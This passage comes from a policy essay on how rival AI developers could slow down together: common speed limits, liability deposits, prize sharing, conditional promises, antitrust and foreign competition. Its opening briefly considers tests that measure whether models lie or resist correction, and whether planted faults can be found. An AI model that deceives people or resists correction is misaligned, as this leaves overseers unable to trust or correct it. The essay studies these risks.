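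A and B may also agree on every result but disagree about which matters most. If A's models lie more often and B's models resist correction more often, no test can show how to weigh one fault against the other. Testing also can't settle whether Claude has interests that deserve protection, or how much risk people should accept for its sake. Someone with the authority to decide those questions has to do so, and neither an auditor nor a rival has that authority.

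The design itself leaves other gaps. A method that works on an open base model may behave differently on a company's own, much larger model. Because A and B write the tests, the tests won't cover a danger that neither has thought of. The third party could reserve a share of the tests for outsiders who distrust both methods, but this would help only with dangers those outsiders thought of.

Finally, training matched models, planting faults, running the tests and repeating some of them might take most of a year, and A and B would both release new models in that time. The loser could then say that the verdict applied to an obsolete version of its method. For the result to bind either company, both would have to hold back their most capable systems until the tests ended, and each would want proof that the other was doing so.

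## Common speed limits, liability and shared gains

Developers A and B could slow down without settling whose method is safe, because a speed limit can bind both equally. Suppose A thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster if its own system comes first and a 40 percent chance if B's does, while B believes the reverse. If each is equally likely to finish first, both put the overall risk at 25 percent. A rule that gave each company enough extra time to halve its risk would cut that to 12.5 percent by both companies' estimates. A would be just as likely to finish first as before, so the saviour premium gives it no reason to refuse.

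The case for waiting is weaker if A thinks more time won't improve B's method. Halving only A's risk lowers the overall risk from 25 to 22.5 percent. If A considers its own method already safe and B's beyond repair, it gains nothing from waiting.

### How much a common rule might achieve

Gan's model covers the period between an AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each devote a fixed share of their computing power to making AI more capable. A disaster at any of them wipes out what all three stand to gain. Arriving early improves a company's odds of winning a commercial prize, so a company a year ahead of two rivals who are tied with each other wins 55 percent of the time instead of 33 percent.

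| | Share of computing power for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They race, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets one share for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

The common rule is the share that maximises the three companies' combined payoff. Under it, another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the hazard rate summed over the whole period) by at least 0.25 points, enough to make up for receiving the profits a month later. A racing company will wait that month only if the hazard falls by at least 8.3 points. Of these, 0.25 make up for the later profits, 0.5 arise because each company counts only its own third of the hazard, and 7.5 come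 from the contest for the prize.

Removing the contest alone would close 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if the companies first counted all the hazard their own research adds, removing the contest would close only another 39 percent. The order matters because the two effects multiply. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger it creates is also three times as willing to run risks for the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for about 65 percent of the gap.

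The 75 percent risk and the 18 months are assumptions that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose to spend half their computing power on research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to explain a race that fast, but it can't show that the contest drives real companies.

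If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the common rule still lowers the risk to 3.8 percent. It allows a research share of 0.72 percent, which by Gan's formula lengthens the 18 months to about 48. The contest now accounts for 44 percent of the gap on average, less than the share that comes from the companies ignoring most of the hazard. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is below about 12 percent, no strength of contest makes the companies choose the assumed pace.

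A research share of 0.06 percent would feel like a ban, because it cuts the computing power for capability research more than 800-fold on the first day. But computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months the same share amounts to over three times the research computing power that a racing company started with. No government has proposed anything close to this, and the row with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what a politically realistic rule could do.

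One company's restraint reduces the risk much less than a common rule does. If a single company adopts the 0.06 percent share, its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction under the common rule. All three companies are equally dangerous in the model. In a safety dispute, A would expect stopping alone to reduce the risk even less, because it thinks the companies still racing are the dangerous ones.

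Audits do little to slow research. If they persuade every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety instead of 5 percent, racing companies put all the rest into capability research, and the risk falls only from 75 to 54 percent. With the same safety spending and a common rule on speed, it would be about 4 percent. Auditing makes each month of research safer but doesn't reduce what a company gains by finishing ahead, which is why the White House Accord doesn't slow the race in Gan's model.

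Gan finds one other way to reach the slow pace, in which every company publishes its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. In a safety dispute, however, A would be giving its advances to the company whose training it distrusts.

### The proposals of 30 November 2026

Anthropic announced its own delay at the end of November, postponing training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It said no specific incident prompted the decision, as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data, will start in January at the earliest, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*.

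Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Both could be right, because the delay keeps a product from customers for a long time while Anthropic's other research continues.

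A waiting period, one of the five principles for legislation in Amodei's essay, would slow that research. For the first 60 to 90 days, a developer couldn't use a significantly more capable model to make later models more capable, and a government agency could extend the period. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors faster than people can study them. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which still allows it to use the new model for safety research once it has judged the model safe.

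Lifland's median estimates for the two periods are below. They assume that a developer follows the rule throughout the period of rapid progress, and their uncertainty ranges are wide.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

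A fixed wait slows developers proportionally more as AI research gets faster. If a developer needs six months to build each generation of models, a 14-day wait adds at most 8 percent to that time. If AI has cut the build time to two weeks, the same wait could double it. The real effect would be smaller in both cases, because staff and older models keep working during the wait.

A and B can apply a waiting period if they agree on whether a model is more capable than the last one, even if they disagree about whether it is safe. Their dispute over safety methods can still affect the exemption for safety research, since A may describe as safety research something that B considers a way to build stronger models.

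Amodei's fifth principle depends much more directly on a judgement about safety. It would block a company from training or deploying a model above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. Lifland supports giving the government power to block models, but he expects contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an inspector can measure without judging any company's training method.

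OpenAI published two principles for the whole industry a few hours after Amodei's essay appeared. In InfoQ's account, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose:

- a ceiling on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, which would rise as safety, security and alignment improve
- a requirement that developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models cross each capability threshold

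The ceiling partly avoids the safety dispute. Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control a system far beyond their understanding even if it were perfectly aligned. A and B could therefore accept the same ceiling while each trusted only its own method, though they would start arguing again when somebody proposed raising it. The second principle requires a judgement about safeguards from the start.

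Both principles also need a common measure of capability. Eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On OpenAI's internal scale, log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for later models. Companies could agree not to go below a given figure until they had better ways to monitor their models. All of them would need to use the same secret test text, and the figure would not reflect much of what a model gains from later training, such as practice at long tasks.

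### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Developers can also promise restraint on the condition that their rivals show it too. Anthropic's policy moved in this direction in early 2026. According to the revised text quoted in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, the company now promises to delay a dangerous model only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

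That condition binds only a company that is clearly ahead. If A and B were level and both adopted the clause, neither would ever have to delay. The company also decides for itself whether it has a significant lead, and it has a commercial reason to decide that it doesn't.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that stopping alone while competitors went ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone." In Gan's model, however, one company's restraint does help somewhat, lowering the risk from 75 to 57 percent. According to Fortune (2026), the revised policy also commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts.

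A developer's promise to match its rival's safety testing can keep standards up. Suppose developer B gains 10 by skipping a test if developer A keeps testing, but ends up 5 worse off if A skips it too. If B knows that A will notice and follow, B does better to keep testing. But the same promise can lower standards if A wrongly concludes that B has skipped the test. A then skips it, B sees this and skips it as well, and both end up worse off even though neither wanted to cheat.

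OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that OpenAI says so publicly and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. A company in a safety dispute can easily decide that such a condition has been met. If company A thinks company B's training method is unsound, A will never see B's safeguards as comparable, however much B spends on them.

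A conditional promise would work better if it named an action that outsiders can observe. A could promise to keep a 60-day waiting period for as long as B and two other named companies do the same and evaluators inside each company confirm it. Neither A nor B would have to judge the other's method. Fortune reports that Anthropic has set a roughly similar condition for a full pause, saying it would support one if well-resourced developers in several countries agreed to stop on the same terms. But if every company makes its promise conditional on all the others, somebody has to collect the promises and announce when the last one has arrived.

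### Liability when developers disagree about the risk

Liability leaves the choice of speed to each company but makes a disaster more expensive for whoever causes it. Tan proposes that a developer put money in an escrow account or a catastrophe bond before it deploys. In his formula, the developer loses this money if its system causes a disaster. The follower loses nothing extra, so the danger no longer counts equally against leading and following.

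With Tan's earlier numbers (a cost of 10, damage of 100 to each company and a 0.6 chance of success), a liability of 100 raises the minimum prize at which a developer leads from 17 to 83. A liability of 200 raises it to 150, the planner's threshold. In general, the right liability is twice the damage to one company, because the planner counts the damage to both.

Tan concedes that no company could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but notes that a smaller amount would still discourage some deployments. He expects liability to work best for disasters that are severe but survivable.

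Disagreement causes a separate problem, because a developer that is sure of its method expects to pay very little. In the table, A puts B's chance of success at 0.6 throughout.

| A's estimate of its own chance of success | What A expects to pay if the liability is 200 | Prize at which A deploys | Liability needed to make A wait for a prize of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 80 | above 150 | 200 |
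| 0.9 | 20 | any | 1,550 |
| 0.99 | 2 | any | 17,750 |

The saviour premium is partly responsible for the problem here. In the second row, A expects to pay 20 and spends 10 on deployment, but it also expects to prevent 30 of harm by keeping B from going first.

A regulator can't see these estimates, so it doesn't know which row a developer belongs in. A liability of 200 stops the developer with doubts but not the confident ones, which makes the unilateralist's curse worse. A liability of 17,750 would stop the confident ones, but then the developer in the first row would wait unless the prize were nearly 12,000. Asking the companies how sure they are wouldn't help if the answer determined what they had to pay.

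A charge that doesn't depend on a disaster is much less sensitive to belief. Tan's text describes one, although his formula doesn't include it. The developer would forfeit its deposit for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything went wrong. To make A wait for a prize of 150, the deposit would have to be 80 in the first row, 155 in the second and about 178 in the third, a far narrower range than 200 to 17,750. But a certificate requires someone to decide whether A's method is safe. A government could avoid this by charging every company that deploys before a certain date, which would in effect be a speed limit.

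Compulsory insurance would replace the developer's estimate of the risk with an insurer's. If the liability is 200 and the insurer thinks the chance of disaster is 40 percent, A pays about 80 however confident A is. The insurer would have to judge the dispute with almost no past disasters to learn from, although competing insurers would at least have money at stake in judging it correctly.

Ordinary American liability law mostly asks whether a company took reasonable care. Amodei wants to keep that standard and add regulation, and he says that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect a company from claims (Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees). In a safety dispute, a court would decide only after the harm whether A's training method counted as reasonable care, and B's staff would probably be among the few qualified witnesses.

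### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to give the follower a share of the prize. If the share is *S*, a developer that agrees with its rival about the risk leads only when the prize exceeds *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*p*), where *I* is the cost of deployment and *p* is the chance that the system is safe. With the same numbers, a share of 44 percent raises the threshold from 17 to 150, the planner's threshold. With equal shares, no prize is large enough to make a developer lead.

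Developers that distrust each other's methods would still race even if they shared the gains equally. Suppose the prize is 100, and A puts its own chance of success at 0.9 and B's at 0.6. By leading instead of following, A gains 110 without sharing and 35 with equal shares. The saviour premium accounts for 30 of that 35. The other 5 arises because A thinks a prize to share is more likely if its own system comes first.

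Sharing works better when combined with liability, as Tan argues. In a safety dispute, it also matters who receives the liability payment. Suppose a company that causes a disaster must pay its rival 100, enough to cover the rival's whole loss. A no longer suffers if B's system fails, so the saviour premium disappears. If the companies also share the prize equally, A expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 15 from leading and 0.6 × 50 = 30 from following. A would rather let B go first, even though it thinks B's system is four times as likely to fail as its own, and B would likewise rather let A go first. This works only if both companies survive the disaster, a court can enforce the payment and the company at fault is able to pay.

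A windfall clause shares the prize with the public instead of the rival. Companies sign a promise to donate a large part of any extreme profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model, where enmity measures how much a team minds losing. A pledge makes winning less different from losing, so it shrinks enmity by a factor of

(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*d*)

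where τ is the share of the prize that the winner donates, and *d* measures how little the companies value the donation, from 0 (as much as keeping the money) to 1 (no better than a disaster).

In the earlier example, the leader was ahead by 0.2, enmity was 0.5 and the leader chose a safety level of 0.4. Suppose the companies pledge half the prize and *d* is 0.2. Enmity falls to about 0.28 and the leader's safety rises to 0.72. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.4 to about 0.65, and the follower's from 0.2 to about 0.47. Both companies gain from signing because the safer race more than makes up for the money they give away.

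The clause can take effect only once every competitor has signed, so no company has to fear being the only one to pledge, but this also gives every company a veto. Enforcement is harder, since a company rich enough to trigger the clause might also be powerful enough to escape it. In the calculation, enmity also depends on who gets the benefits. If A minds losing because it expects B's system to cause a disaster, donations won't reduce A's enmity.

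### The antitrust obstacle

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint slowdown looks much like one of those agreements. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists a promise to pause when models breach a safety threshold among the useful forms of cooperation, and output restrictions, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information among the legal concerns. Companies may avoid even lawful cooperation because they can't be sure how regulators will see it.

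On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Executives can make similar speeches without having agreed to anything, so the subscribers may have trouble proving their claim. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to keep executives from discussing a slowdown with each other.

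In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination on pace are "legally challenging, and will require government support". He asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work needn't wait for one. Felstead suggests a safe harbour (legal protection for specified conduct) modelled on existing rules for joint research and information-sharing. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

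The case against an exemption is that companies could use it to protect profits. Competitors allowed to discuss how fast to develop can easily go on to discuss prices, or who should launch first. Customers would lose some of the benefits of faster progress. Gan's common rule illustrates the worry, because the pace that maximises the companies' combined payoff is the pace a cartel would choose. His calculation leaves out what customers lose from delay and what everyone outside the companies would lose in a catastrophe. He thinks the model supports treating agreements about research pace differently from agreements about prices, but says it doesn't prove an exemption harmless.

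An exemption would carry an extra danger in a safety dispute. If three companies train their models in similar ways and a fourth does not, the three could agree on a standard that only the fourth fails, sincerely believing that it protects the public. Guidance that covered waiting periods and computing limits but not the choice of training method would reduce this danger. A law imposing the same limits would remove the need for an agreement between rivals.

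### Incumbents and foreign rivals

A law that treats every company alike can still favour the ones already in front. A speed limit preserves the order of the race, and Karpf points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is currently winning. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, objects more specifically to the model legislation that Anthropic's lobbyists have circulated. According to his figures, which InfoQ reproduces, the draft defines a frontier model as one trained with 10²⁵ computing operations, while the most advanced models now use about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many. California and New York set their thresholds at 10²⁶.

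According to Sacks, the draft also counts the computing power that went into a model before a company acquired it. A start-up that adapted a free model of that size could therefore face audits and evaluators on its premises. If Sacks has described the draft correctly, it doesn't fit well with Amodei's statement that the rules Anthropic supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Legislators could fix this by raising the threshold or tying it to the largest current models. A waiting period also needs to cover only models significantly more capable than existing ones, which would exempt nearly every small company.

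Competition and safety may conflict. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent when two companies race, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. A rule that kept newcomers out could therefore lower the risk while enriching the existing companies. But a common speed limit lowers the risk far more than removing a competitor does, so a government can make the race safer without reducing the number of companies.

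Foreign rivals are a more serious difficulty, since an American rule doesn't bind a Chinese developer. If the American companies had a one-year lead and were willing to use all of it, Gan's results for an allowed delay of 12 months would apply, and the risk would fall from 75 to 47 percent rather than to 6 percent. The benefit would be smaller if foreign developers sped up when they saw a chance to catch up.

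Amodei would protect the American lead with tighter export controls on chips and better security, use part of it to work on safety, and also seek coordination with China. He rejects a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

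They disagree about how much a year or two would improve safety. The disagreement also involves the saviour premium on a larger scale. An American company that distrusts a domestic rival's training can at least test the rival's models and hire its former staff. It knows less about how a Chinese laboratory trains its internal models, and the laboratory knows equally little about the company's training. With an international limit on computing power, neither government would have to judge the other's methods, but inspectors would need access to data centres in both countries.
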